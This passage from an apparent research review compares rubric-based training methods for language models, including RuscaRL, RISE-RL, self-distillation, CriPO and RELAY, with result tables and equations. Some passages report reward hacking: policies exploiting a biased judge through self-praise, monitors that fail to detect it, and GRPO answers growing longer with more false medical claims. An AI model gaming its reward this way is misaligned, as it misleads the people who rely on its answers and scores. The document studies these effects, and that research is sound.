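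That rules out length as the reason for the difference between the judges. But length could have played a part within a run, particularly under the strong judge, where medical answers still nearly tripled in length while the gap closed. The lengths also appear to come from prompt-only answers, whereas the gap is calculated on answers written with the rubric in the prompt.

The prompt with the rubric also tells the policy to be careful and helpful, to produce the best possible answer and to stay truthful, while the other prompt has no system message. Some of the gap may therefore come from these instructions rather than the rubric.

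Work on mathematics suggests that such an effect can be large. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, compared a small Qwen3 model's token probabilities with and without a worked solution in the prompt. The content of the solution accounted for 29.6% of the divergence, and the instructions and layout around it accounted for 15.4%. The other 55.0% came from the template for the model's thinking mode, which only one of the two versions used. Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison doesn't have this difference in thinking mode, but the instructions and layout in the mathematics experiment had about half as much effect as the solution.

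A simple control would be to keep the instructions but remove the rubric or replace it with an unrelated one. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) used a control of this kind for training. They trained a small Qwen3 model to imitate a copy of itself that was given a polished solution, and its accuracy rose by 3.1 percentage points. When the copy was given no solution, accuracy still rose by 1.8 points. Without a similar control, we can't tell how much of the self-internalization gap comes from the criteria.

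### What training leaves unlearned

The checks on the rubric-in-prompt answers also show that training gave the policy little of the benefit of seeing a rubric. Before any rubric training, the model scored 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science when it could see the criteria. No checkpoint came near either score without the rubric in its prompt. The gap between scores with and without the rubric never fell below 0.45 in medicine or 0.32 in science.

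Showing the untrained model the rubric added 0.51 to its score in medicine. Training against the weak judge added at most 0.13 to the score without the rubric, about a quarter as much. In science the gains were 0.35 and 0.05, a ratio of about a sixth. Other models also gain from seeing the rubric. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) found gains of 31 to 46 points for four untrained Qwen models and used the effect as a training signal.

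Much of what the rubric adds is information that a model could not know was wanted without seeing the rubric. These figures are therefore weaker evidence that the policy internalised very little of the rubric than they would be if it were a general guide to good writing.

### Rubrics give away part of the answer

One criterion in the medical data requires the answer to say that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A model that sees this criterion can rephrase it without having to recall the fact or work out that it is relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 70.6% of the rubrics' weight as rewarding factual content, including topics to mention and items to list.

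The criteria contain so much of the answer because the dataset's developers had a language model write them from both the question and a reference answer. The prompts described in *RubricHub* (2026) ask for criteria that together cover everything needed to recreate the reference answer's strengths. If that answer includes a clarification or safety note that the question didn't call for, the rubric should require it too.

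Wang and colleagues showed with their leakage figures that a model can infer only a minority of such criteria from the question. They considered the inferable criteria a flaw, because a policy could earn credit by paraphrasing the question. For the self-internalization gap, the problem is instead the criteria that a model can't infer, because a policy that sees only the question has to guess them.

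In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026) distinguish "hard" information, such as the answer to a mathematics problem, from "soft" information, such as a rubric, which many different answers can satisfy. When they showed a model a reference answer, it gave that exact text a much higher probability than other good answers, but showing it a rubric did not have this effect. So a rubric leaves the wording open, but it can still reveal the facts. In their example about mild ear pain, one criterion lists infections, earwax and swimmer's ear as possible causes.

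Hossain and colleagues prove that a divergence of this kind has a lower limit. Let $z$ be what the model can see, $R$ the hidden information and $A$ the next token. If $q$ gives the probabilities with the hidden information and $p$ those without it, then

$$\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid z,R)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid z)\big)\big]=I(A;R\mid Z=z)$$

A model without the hidden information does best by averaging the predictions it would make with each possible version of that information. The remaining divergence is the mutual information $I$, which measures how much the next token depends on which version was in the prompt.

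Suppose a user asks why their iron tablets aren't working, and two equally likely rubrics could accompany the question. With the first rubric, the next word is "tea" with probability 0.9 and "calcium" with probability 0.1. With the second, the probabilities are reversed. The best policy that sees only the question gives each word a probability of 0.5, and its divergence from either rubric's distribution is about 0.37. More training cannot reduce this divergence unless the question contains a clue about which rubric applies.

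*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) and *DemoPSD* (2026) describe the same limit, and *DemoPSD* says it holds whatever the model's capacity. But each training prompt in Mahmoud and colleagues' data has only one rubric, so a policy could get around the limit on those prompts by memorising the facts that go with each one. *Self-Distilled RLVR* warns that training a model to match a version of itself with hidden information encourages this memorisation. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the gap on held-out prompts, so the limit still applies to their figures.

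A persistent gap is therefore not evidence that internalisation has failed. It may reflect a missing habit, such as saying when to see a doctor, a fact the policy has learned but leaves out, a fact it has never learned, or an arbitrary choice by whoever wrote the rubric. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of related training methods, argues that hidden information is safe to train on if the model can reconstruct it from the input it will receive later, and harmful if the model has to memorise it. By that test, training on advice to see a doctor is safe, while training on an unfamiliar fact about plasma volume is harmful.

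Researchers could separate these cases by measuring the gap with only the general criteria in the prompt, then with only the factual ones. Progress on the general criteria would be much better evidence of internalisation than a single figure for the whole rubric.

The measure would be even more informative with a fixed checklist, like the nine-item one for research ideas. If every prompt has the same rubric, $R$ never varies and the mutual information is zero, so the gap could in principle close completely. Any remaining gap would then mean that the policy had not fully learned to write as it does with the checklist in its prompt, although the gap could also come from the instructions around the checklist.

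### A small gap can accompany worse answers

Even a gap of zero would show only that the policy writes as it would with the rubric in its prompt. Whether that is desirable depends on the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the final checkpoint, so a developer relying on it would have seen no reason to stop training. Yet judges without the rubric mostly preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the final checkpoint.

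This result also limits what we can conclude from the agreement between the gap and the reference reward. The reference judges scored answers against the same rubric that the researchers put in the policy's prompt, so both measures miss whatever it omits. Mahmoud and colleagues did not report how rubric-free judges rated the answers written with the rubric in the prompt. If those answers are also bloated or inaccurate, a smaller gap means that the policy has moved closer to a poor standard of writing.

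A policy might close some of the self-internalization gap just by learning how rubric-guided answers usually begin and end. Bablani and colleagues later measured the KL divergence between the rubric-in-prompt and prompt-only versions of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained. On HealthBench prompts, the divergence averaged 0.373 per token over whole answers but 0.326 over the middle 80%, which implies about 0.56 at the beginnings and ends. Bablani and colleagues attribute the divergence there mostly to style. They scored prompt-only answers, so their figures are not directly comparable with the self-internalization gap.

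Zhang and colleagues measured how much a worked solution in the prompt raised the probability of a model's own mathematics answers. A full solution raised the probability of correct answers more than incorrect ones when the model answered directly, but did the opposite when the model reasoned at length first. How well a change in token probabilities reflects quality can therefore depend on whether the scored answers include long reasoning.

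No independent group seems to have tested the self-internalization gap as a stopping signal. Rezaei and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the original paper, cite the gap as similar to the divergence that their method reduces, but don't test it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an experiment that would suit such a test. They gave a judge a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and tracked the score with and without the bonus to see when the policy began to exploit it. An AI agent that read the training logs placed the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average across six runs, while two simpler monitors each missed it in three of the runs.

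Their comparison did not include the self-internalization gap. Self-praise would be hard to detect with this measure, because a policy that has learned to praise its own answers may do so whether or not the rubric is in its prompt, which would leave the gap unchanged.

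## Showing the rubric during training and then removing it

A model scores much higher when it can see the rubric than it ever does without it, even after ordinary rubric training. Several groups have therefore tried putting the criteria in the prompt during training and removing them later. With the criteria visible, the model writes better answers for the algorithm to reinforce, including answers with behaviours it would almost never produce otherwise. The question is how much of the improvement remains once the criteria are removed.

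### Criteria that fade from the prompt

Zhou and colleagues call their method RuscaRL, short for Rubric-Scaffolded Reinforcement Learning. In educational psychology, scaffolding is help that a teacher gradually withdraws from a learner. For each training prompt, the policy writes eight answers, and before each one it sees a different share of the rubric. The instructions list points to include and points to avoid, and the policy must not mention the list in its answer. The judge then scores every answer against the whole rubric.

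For answer $i$ in a group of $G$, the share of criteria shown is

$$\lambda_i(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(t-t_0)}}\cdot\frac{G-i}{G-1}$$

Here $t$ is the progress of training, from 0 to 1. The fraction on the right sets how much help each answer in the group gets, from the most for answer 1 to none for answer 8. The fraction on the left is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0. It reaches one half at $t_0$, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply it falls. The main experiment used $\alpha=125$ and $t_0=0.2$.

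The table shows this calculation for answer 4, whose fraction within the group is 4/7, and a rubric of 12 criteria. The medical rubrics had 11.5 criteria on average.

| Training completed | Sigmoid | Share shown to answer 4 | Criteria shown to answer 4 | Criteria shown to answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 57% | 7 | 12 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 29% | 3 | 6 |
| 30% | 0.00 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With these settings the withdrawal is abrupt, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as gradual. The sigmoid drops from 0.9 to 0.1 in about 3.5% of training, or roughly 12 of 350 steps in the medical run. That run went through its 4,500 prompts five times, so most prompts appeared once with criteria and four times without.

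### Learning from an answer written with help

RuscaRL samples answers with rubric criteria in the prompt, but its update changes the probability of those answers given the user's prompt alone. This trains the model to write such answers without seeing the criteria. If the update used the probability given both the prompt and the criteria, it would mainly train the model to use a rubric, which it won't have later.

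This choice departs from the usual theory. When answers are sampled from one distribution to train another, the standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the two probabilities. In the invented example about blood-pressure tablets, the model gave "Stand" a probability of 0.40 with the rubric and 0.05 without it, so the correction would cut that word's update to an eighth of its size. The correction shrinks updates most for words that appeared only because of the rubric, which are the words the method is supposed to teach.

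RuscaRL instead compares the policy's current prompt-only probability with its prompt-only probability before the update, a ratio that starts at 1. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a true correction. Training with this ratio scored 56.4 on HealthBench-500, a set of 500 HealthBench conversations held out of training. The standard correction scored 44.8, which they attribute to its higher variance, and using the probabilities with the rubric in view scored 45.7.

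### Results with Qwen2.5-7B

The table compares four versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the third column, the whole rubric stayed in the prompt throughout training.

| Test | Untrained | Rubric never removed | Ordinary rubric training | RuscaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-500 | 23.4 | 36.8 | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| LLMEval-Med (clinical questions) | 48.0 | 56.1 | 56.5 | 65.3 |
| MedQA | 61.8 | 57.9 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
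| WritingBench | 45.2 | 45.9 | 53.7 | 56.1 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 37.4 | 38.3 | 38.8 | 38.6 |

The training judge was Qwen3-32B, while GPT-4.1 scored the two open-ended medical tests, so the gains on those tests don't depend on reusing the same judge. On HealthBench-500, RuscaRL's advantage over ordinary training was larger for two newer models, at 6.9 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 7.8 for a 30-billion-parameter one. It had no advantage in creative writing.

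The low scores in the third column show why removing the rubric matters. Zhou and colleagues also tested different removal schedules within RuscaRL. Showing the criteria throughout training did much worse than removing them on the sigmoid schedule, and removing them more slowly also did worse. They attribute this to the policy coming to depend on the guidance. Varying how much of the rubric was shown for each of the eight answers in a group worked better than showing the full rubric for all eight, for four or for none.

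The method seems to work mainly by giving the model good examples early. When the researchers first trained the model to imitate answers that GPT-4.1 had written with the criteria in view, RuscaRL's lead over ordinary rubric training on HealthBench-500 shrank from 4.4 points to 1.4. With a version of the model that had no instruction training, RuscaRL fell 1.1 points behind.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the trained policy wrote answers that were unlikely under the untrained model. For each answer, they divided the trained model's average per-token probability by the untrained model's. The median ratio was 2.19 for RuscaRL and 1.46 for ordinary training, so RuscaRL had moved further from its starting point. The reported mean of 5,425 is misleading because one answer with a ratio of 2.6 million accounts for about 97% of it.

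### A collapse when the rubric disappears

Hou and colleagues trained RuscaRL as a baseline for their own method, RISE-RL. They used Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, and trained a separate policy for each of RubricHub's writing, chat, health and science subjects. The criteria disappeared after about 100 of the 500 training steps. The reward collapsed at that point in both runs whose training curves they show. It recovered gradually but stayed below its initial level until the end of training.

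Some of this fall would be expected even if nothing had gone wrong. During the first 100 steps, the policy could see criteria when writing most of its answers, so the reward measured how well it used them. Because a rubric in the prompt raises even an untrained model's score, a policy that learned nothing would earn high rewards for 100 steps and then drop back to its ordinary level. Evidence of internalisation therefore has to come from scores after the rubric is removed, compared with those of the untrained model and of a model given ordinary rubric training.

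The table makes that comparison for the 14-billion-parameter model, using prompt-only answers.

| Test | Untrained | RuscaRL | Ordinary rubric training | RISE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreativeWriting-V3 | 64.94 | 42.78 | 64.93 | 70.96 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 21.09 | 45.96 | 49.94 | 57.97 |
| HealthBench | 43.85 | 50.92 | 57.92 | 59.44 |
| MedQA | 73.51 | 77.39 | 78.22 | 81.57 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 52.61 | 46.13 | 55.98 | 59.60 |
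| Average of all eight tests | 57.12 | 58.90 | 67.19 | 70.52 |

RuscaRL raised the average score across eight tests by less than two points, while ordinary rubric training raised it by ten. RuscaRL's 22-point loss in creative writing explains only part of the difference, because on the other seven tests it gained an average of 5.2 points and ordinary training gained 11.5.

Hou and colleagues suggest that a long list of criteria can distract the policy from the user's request, and that mixing guided and unguided answers makes training unstable. GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, and in RuscaRL an unguided answer can share a group with up to seven guided ones. Even a good unguided answer will often fall below that average, so training with the criteria in view can make the policy less likely to produce answers it already writes well without them. When Hou and colleagues tested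 their own method with guided and unguided answers in one group, scores fell on all four writing and health benchmarks.

### Why the experiments disagree

Researchers have little incentive to tune a competitor's method, so a poor result reported by a rival should be read with some caution. Two other rival groups ran RuscaRL. The last column shows RuscaRL's score minus the score from ordinary rubric training.

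| Experiment | Training data | Steps | RuscaRL's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 4,500 HealthBench conversations | about 350 | +4.4 to +7.8 on HealthBench-500 |
| Hou and colleagues | RubricHub, four subjects | 500 | −8.0 and −8.3, average of eight tests |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | RubricHub and a science dataset | up to 300 | −0.4 and −0.6, average of seven tests |
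| Huang and colleagues | 2,460 RubricHub science questions | 100 | −2.0, average of four tests |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports no collapse in creative writing, where RuscaRL raised the scores of its two models by 6.2 and 2.5 points. Huang and colleagues found only small losses relative to the untrained model, of less than one point on two of their four tests. So a severe collapse is not inevitable, but none of the three rivals reproduced RuscaRL's overall advantage.

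The training settings may explain part of the poor result. Hou and colleagues ran RuscaRL with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model and with conservative sampling, which makes the eight answers more alike. They trained their ordinary baseline without the penalty. Zhou and colleagues used the same penalty and sampling in their successful Qwen3 runs, so these settings alone should not cause a collapse, but they could still make RuscaRL perform worse than a baseline with no penalty for drifting.

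After step 100, RuscaRL is ordinary rubric training, so it had 400 steps to catch up. On the two writing tests, the smaller model averaged 57.1 after 280 steps of ordinary training and 47.7 with RuscaRL. Either the guided stage did lasting damage, or the settings slowed the training that followed. Running ordinary rubric training with RuscaRL's exact settings would show which explanation is right.

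RubricHub's rubrics also often have 20 to 30 criteria, about twice as many as Zhou and colleagues' medical rubrics, so the most heavily guided answers came from much longer prompts. That fits Hou and colleagues' explanation about distraction, although *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used RubricHub without a collapse. For some models, Zhou and colleagues also adjusted when they removed the rubric, from 10% to 30% of the way through training, whereas Hou and colleagues and Huang and colleagues always removed it at 20%.

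Repetition may also matter. In the original medical run, every prompt came back several times after its criteria had been removed, so the policy could practise answering without them. Hou and colleagues' health and science runs went through the training prompts barely once in 500 steps. But their chat run went through its prompts about three times and still did worse than ordinary training, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. The original test may also have favoured RuscaRL, because the training and test conversations came from the same benchmark and reflected the same physicians' grading habits.

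Even when RuscaRL matched ordinary training, it reproduced the rubric's faults. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, its medical answers' scores on the physicians' separate criteria fell as much as those from ordinary training.

### Guidance only for what the policy misses

RISE-RL keeps answers written with rubric criteria in the prompt out of the ordinary GRPO group. The policy first writes eight answers from the prompt alone, and GRPO trains it on these as usual. Hou and colleagues then give each criterion a priority equal to its weight multiplied by the number of answers that missed it. A criterion worth 6 points that all eight answers missed gets a priority of 48, while one worth 9 points that two answers missed gets 18. The researchers add the five highest-priority criteria to the prompt, and the policy writes eight more answers.

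Following those five criteria may make an answer worse on others. The judge therefore scores the guided answers against the full rubric, and RISE-RL keeps only those that beat the average unguided answer. It then removes the criteria and calculates the probability $p_t$ that the policy would give each token of a kept answer from the original prompt. Each token contributes the loss

$$-\log\frac{p_t}{p_t+\gamma},\qquad \gamma=0.1$$

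which has the same effect as imitating the token with a weight of $\gamma/(p_t+\gamma)$. "Stand", with a prompt-only probability of 0.05, gets a weight of 0.67. The next word, "up", which was almost certain anyway at 0.95, gets 0.10. The training therefore concentrates on words that the policy would be unlikely to write without guidance. Answers that beat the unguided average by more also count for more, and the whole loss enters the update with a small coefficient of 0.05 or 0.01.

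To decide when to stop the guidance, Hou and colleagues track the guided-minus-unguided reward difference:

$$\Delta_r=\bar r_{\text{guided}}-\bar r_{\text{unguided}}$$

This resembles the rubric-in-prompt lift, but it covers a few criteria that change as the policy improves. The researchers removed the guidance at the step where the difference had levelled off in a preliminary run. For the larger model, that was step 80 in writing and step 60 in health.

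A narrowing difference between performance with and without guidance suggests that the policy has started to do unaided what it previously did only with guidance. But as with the self-internalization gap, the policy may instead have become worse at following guidance, or the criteria it still misses may be ones it can't meet even with guidance. If the difference levels off above zero, guidance still improves the answers, but the policy has stopped learning to make those improvements without it. The measure is therefore more useful for deciding when to remove the guidance than for judging how much the policy has internalised.

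### Gains after the guidance ends

On the 14-billion-parameter model, RISE-RL beat ordinary rubric training by 3.3 points on MedQA and 3.6 on GPQA-Diamond, two tests that don't rely on a judge. Those gains are about 43 of 1,273 questions on MedQA and only about seven of 198 on GPQA-Diamond. GPQA-Diamond scores also varied by one or two points when the researchers re-tested the same model. On the smaller model, the gains were 1.0 and 1.4 points. Each result comes from a single training run.

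Some of the advantage comes from extra computation. On writing tasks, the smaller model scored an average of 2.3 points higher with this method than with ordinary training, but the gap fell to 1.2 points when ordinary training ran for about as long.

One HealthBench case shows a habit that guidance can establish. A criterion required a medical disclaimer and advice to consult an obstetrician before travelling. The untrained model missed it in all eight answers. After 300 steps, the model given ordinary training missed it in five of eight, and the model trained with RISE-RL missed it in none. This is a single example that the researchers selected, but the models answered from the prompt alone.

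Poorly chosen guidance was worse than none on two science tests. The smaller model averaged 63.1 with RISE-RL and 61.1 with ordinary rubric training. The RISE-RL average fell to 59.5 when the researchers picked the five criteria at random, to 60.5 when they picked the ones with the most weight, and to 60.4 when they also trained on guided answers that had not beaten the unguided average. However, most of these differences come from GPQA-Diamond, the noisiest test.

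Removal mattered even though RISE-RL trains on unguided answers throughout. The table shows the larger model's average on three health tests.

| When guidance ended | Average |
|---|---|
| No guidance (ordinary rubric training) | 70.85 |
| Step 20 | 72.00 |
| Step 40 | 72.39 |
| Step 60 | 73.11 |
| Step 100 | 71.99 |
| Never | 71.06 |

Keeping the guidance throughout training lost most of the benefit, and on HealthBench the resulting model scored two points below one trained the ordinary way. The exact step at which guidance ended mattered less. A simpler rule, which ended guidance once the training reward had risen by 0.1, worked about as well as a hand-picked step for writing and slightly better for science.

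Huang and colleagues also replace the fixed schedule. Before each update, they test the policy without guidance and identify its weakest capability on each question. They guide half of the training answers only if that weakness is large enough. Removing this guidance lowered the method's score on 128 development questions by seven points. But in a separate check on 900 questions, guided answers scored only 0.002 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than unguided ones on the capability they were meant to improve. So it is unclear what the policy could have learned from the guided answers, and the seven-point loss may have another cause.

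## Training the model to imitate itself with the rubric in view

RuscaRL and RISE-RL put rubric criteria in the policy's prompt for part of training. Self-distillation instead shows the rubric only to a copy of the model, and trains the policy to predict each token as that copy would. In June 2026 Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI published a version called Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation, which uses no judge and no reward during training. If it improves first drafts as much as GRPO does, the reward itself may contribute little to the improvement after ordinary rubric training.

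### One answer, many corrections

Rezaei and colleagues start with two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, keeps its original weights throughout, and the other is the policy. The policy writes one answer from the prompt alone. The teacher then reads the prompt, the rubric and the policy's answer up to each token, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

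$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid q,\,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid q,R,\,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_S$ is the policy, $\pi_T$ the teacher, $q$ the prompt, $R$ the rubric, and $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer before token $t$. $D$ is a capped Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint.

Suppose a user is starting blood-pressure tablets, the rubric requires a warning about dizziness, and the policy writes "Take one tablet every morning." The probabilities below are invented.

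| Answer so far | Possible next token | Policy | Teacher | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Take | 0.60 | 0.40 | less likely |
| (nothing) | Stand | 0.05 | 0.25 | more likely |
| Take one tablet every | morning | 0.70 | 0.70 | none |
| Take one tablet every morning | full stop | 0.80 | 0.45 | less likely |
| Take one tablet every morning | and | 0.10 | 0.40 | more likely |

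GRPO would raise or lower every token of this answer together. It could not single out "Stand" or "and", because the policy had not written them. GRPO receives one number for a 1,000-token answer, while self-distillation makes 1,000 comparisons, one per token.

Those comparisons don't measure quality, though. The teacher never assesses the finished answer, and when the policy has started an answer badly, the teacher can only predict how to continue it.

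Two of the four models in the experiment reason before they answer. The teacher's prompt asks it not to mention the criteria, but when these two models wrote medical answers with the rubric in the prompt, 70% to 73% of the reasoning referred to it, often criterion by criterion. A policy that copied this would learn to cite a rubric it can't see. The researchers therefore trained only on the tokens of the final answer, which raised scores by two to four points.

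### How much of the lift training recovers

The method depends on how much adding the rubric to the prompt improves the model's score, because the policy can only learn what the teacher does differently with the rubric in view. The table compares this improvement with the gains from training, in percentage points on held-out RubricHub prompts.

| Model | Medicine: lift | Medicine: self-distillation | Medicine: GRPO | Science: lift | Science: self-distillation | Science: GRPO |
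|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 44.0 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 31.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 45.0 | 11.9 | 10.4 | 35.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 46.2 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 35.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 43.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 32.1 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Average | 44.6 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 33.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

Self-distillation recovered about 20% of the lift in medicine and 11% in science. These fractions are rough because the lift and the gains were measured differently. GPT-5.4-mini marked answers to 4,000 training prompts to measure the lift, while the stricter GPT-5.4 marked answers to 300 held-out prompts to measure the gains. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scores 33.0 in medicine on the first measurement and 25.1 on the second.

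The mismatch probably doesn't affect the overall result. With the lifts that Mahmoud and colleagues found for the same 7-billion-parameter model, the share recovered would drop from 26% to 23% in medicine and stay at 10% in science. The researchers also reported each run's best checkpoint as measured on the same 300 prompts, which slightly inflates the results for both training methods.

Rezaei and colleagues suggest measuring the lift before training to predict, with little compute, how well self-distillation will work. This idea fits the difference between the two subjects but not the differences between models. In medicine, the model with the largest lift gained the least.

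### Imitation against reward

On average across four models and two tests per subject, self-distillation raised scores in medicine by 6.1 points and GRPO raised them by 5.9. In science, the gains were 4.9 and 4.5 points, respectively. Rezaei and colleagues treat the two methods as tied, which is reasonable because most results come from a single training run.

The medical average combines tests with different results. Self-distillation gained more than GRPO on RubricHub's held-out prompts, but on HealthBench it gained an average of 3.4 points against GRPO's 4.8, and the 4-billion-parameter model gained nothing from it. So in medicine, reward training carried over better to HealthBench's physician-written rubrics.

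The GRPO runs had also used GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge from Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. When Rezaei and colleagues replaced it with the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, for the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 39.2 in science, well above self-distillation's 35.9, and about the same in medicine (36.7 against 36.8). Its answers were still long with the better judge, averaging about 1,200 tokens in medicine by the end of training, compared with 700 after self-distillation.

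The main practical advantage of self-distillation is that it needed no calls to the judge. GRPO needed about a million for the medical run and 1.6 million for the science run.

### An audit of false claims

The researchers also checked how accurately the 7-billion-parameter model answered 300 HealthBench prompts. GPT-5.4 listed every checkable medical claim in each answer and marked it correct, incorrect or fabricated. The table gives the results before training and at step 450, with GPT-4o-mini as GRPO's judge.

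| Model | Claims per answer | False claims per answer | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.8 | 4.8 | 30.5% |
| Self-distillation | 25.8 | 9.1 | 35.1% |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 17.3 | 45.1% |

The GRPO model also made more correct claims than the others, with about 21 per answer, against 17 after self-distillation and 11 before training. But around 55% of the claims GRPO added were false, compared with 42% of those self-distillation added.

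GPT-5.4 relied on its own knowledge and counted oversimplified claims as incorrect, so the absolute error rates may be too high. Both methods were tested the same way, however, and GRPO's rate was higher at every checkpoint after the start. The audit did not cover GRPO with the stronger judge, so it can't separate the effect of reward training in general from the effect of using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

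Self-distillation also made answers less accurate, although it had no judge to exploit. One possible reason is that the teacher can read facts in the rubric, so it may assign high probability to the start of a specific claim, which the policy then has to finish from memory.

### Does the policy need the right rubric?

A policy that imitates a teacher that can see the criteria does not necessarily learn them. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* by training Qwen3-8B with a similar method and averaging its scores over six tests, mostly in science.

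| What the teacher saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| (untrained model) | 65.9 |
| A rubric for the question | 70.6 |
| Half of that rubric | 70.2 |
| A rubric for a different question | 70.0 |
| The same generic rubric every time | 69.9 |

The model gained 4.7 points when its teacher saw the right rubric, and 4.1 when the teacher saw a rubric for the wrong question. Gu and colleagues suggest that the teacher used the reference answer to make up for bad rubrics, but they describe a teacher that sees only the question and the rubric. A simpler explanation is that any list of criteria makes the teacher more careful and decisive, and that the model learned this general manner.

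That might still count as internalising what rubrics have in common, but it has little to do with the particular criteria. Rezaei and colleagues did not test mismatched rubrics, so the same could be true of part of their gains. They also prompted the teacher, but not the policy, for a "thorough response".

The results depend much more on whose answers the teacher corrects. When Bablani and colleagues used the same basic idea to train Qwen2.5-7B on HealthBench prompts, its score rose from 16.9 to 21.5. When the teacher wrote the training answers, the score fell from 16.9 to 15.4. They also had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then trained it to reproduce them without the rubric, and the score stayed at 16.9. The rubric helped only when the teacher corrected answers that the model had written itself without the rubric in its prompt.

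### CriPO: criteria that GRPO misses or suppresses

Self-distillation can teach words that the policy never writes, while GRPO scores whole answers, so later methods combine them. *CRIPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) proposed keeping GRPO and using self-distillation to repair two of GRPO's failures. The paper, which comes from a different group than FRDA, illustrates both failures with four answers.

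| Answer | Criterion 1 (3 points) | Criterion 2 (3 points) | Criterion 3 (1 point) | Criterion 4 (1 point) | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | unmet | unmet | 6 | +1.61 |
| B | met | unmet | met | unmet | 4 | −0.23 |
| C | unmet | met | met | unmet | 4 | −0.23 |
| D | met | unmet | unmet | unmet | 3 | −1.15 |

Criterion 4 is "unexplored" because no answer meets it. Criterion 3 is "suppressed" because the two answers that meet it score below average overall, so GRPO makes the passages that met it less likely. In the researchers' GRPO runs, 70% to 92% of prompts had an unexplored criterion. Suppressed criteria affected 25% to 30% of prompts in medicine and 6% to 8% in science.

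For unexplored criteria, CriPO gives a copy of the current policy the best answer in the group and up to three of these criteria. It then trains the policy to match the copy's predictions at the tokens where the two differ most.

For suppressed criteria, CriPO prompts the copy to rewrite a below-average answer without the content that met the criterion. Tokens to which the copy now assigns low probability probably carry that content. CriPO cancels the negative advantage on up to ten of them, or gives them a small positive one if no above-average answer met the criterion.

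The main comparison averages five medical and science tests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. CriPO scored 64.1 against GRPO's 61.2 on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and 72.4 against 69.1 on a 4-billion-parameter one. In the ablation, which used the training judge, most of the gain came from treating unexplored criteria, which added 2.4 points on the smaller model and 2.1 on the larger. Correcting suppressed criteria added another 0.6 and 1.5. RuscaRL did better here than in the three earlier tests by rivals, beating GRPO by 1.4 and 2.1 points.

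The number of unexplored criteria changed less than the scores did. In medicine, the average was 3.01 after GRPO and 2.85 after adding CriPO's treatment for these criteria. When the researchers put the missing criteria in the prompt, the models could meet between 43% and 64% of them. So the policy was still missing many criteria that it could meet when prompted with them.

### RELAY: when to stop imitating

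*RELAY* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) starts with GRPO and self-distillation together and finishes with GRPO alone. It uses a frozen teacher that sees the whole rubric. At each position, training changes a token's score by roughly the teacher's probability for that token minus the policy's, which would be +0.20 for "Stand" in the invented example.

The distillation loss applies only to answers that score above their group's average and to low-scoring answers whose advantage is close to zero, which provide almost no training signal for GRPO. The method tracks this loss over blocks of 20 steps and stops using the teacher once the loss has almost stopped falling from one block to the next. In the four main runs, this happened between steps 122 and 171 of 400.

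GPT-5.1, which had no part in training, scored the results. The first four rows use held-out questions from the training datasets.

| Test and model size | Untrained | Self-distillation only | GRPO | CriPO | RELAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 34.9 | 40.2 | 42.2 | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 48.6 | 56.1 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 64.4 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 47.8 | 49.3 | 52.8 | 55.8 | 57.0 |
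| Science, 4 billion | 62.6 | 63.3 | 68.4 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| HealthBench, 1.7 billion | 21.9 | 18.8 | 23.9 | 28.0 | 29.3 |
| HealthBench, 4 billion | 33.8 | 29.2 | 39.5 | 41.9 | 42.6 |

The CriPO column is a reproduction with weaker distillation, because the published setting proved unstable in these runs.

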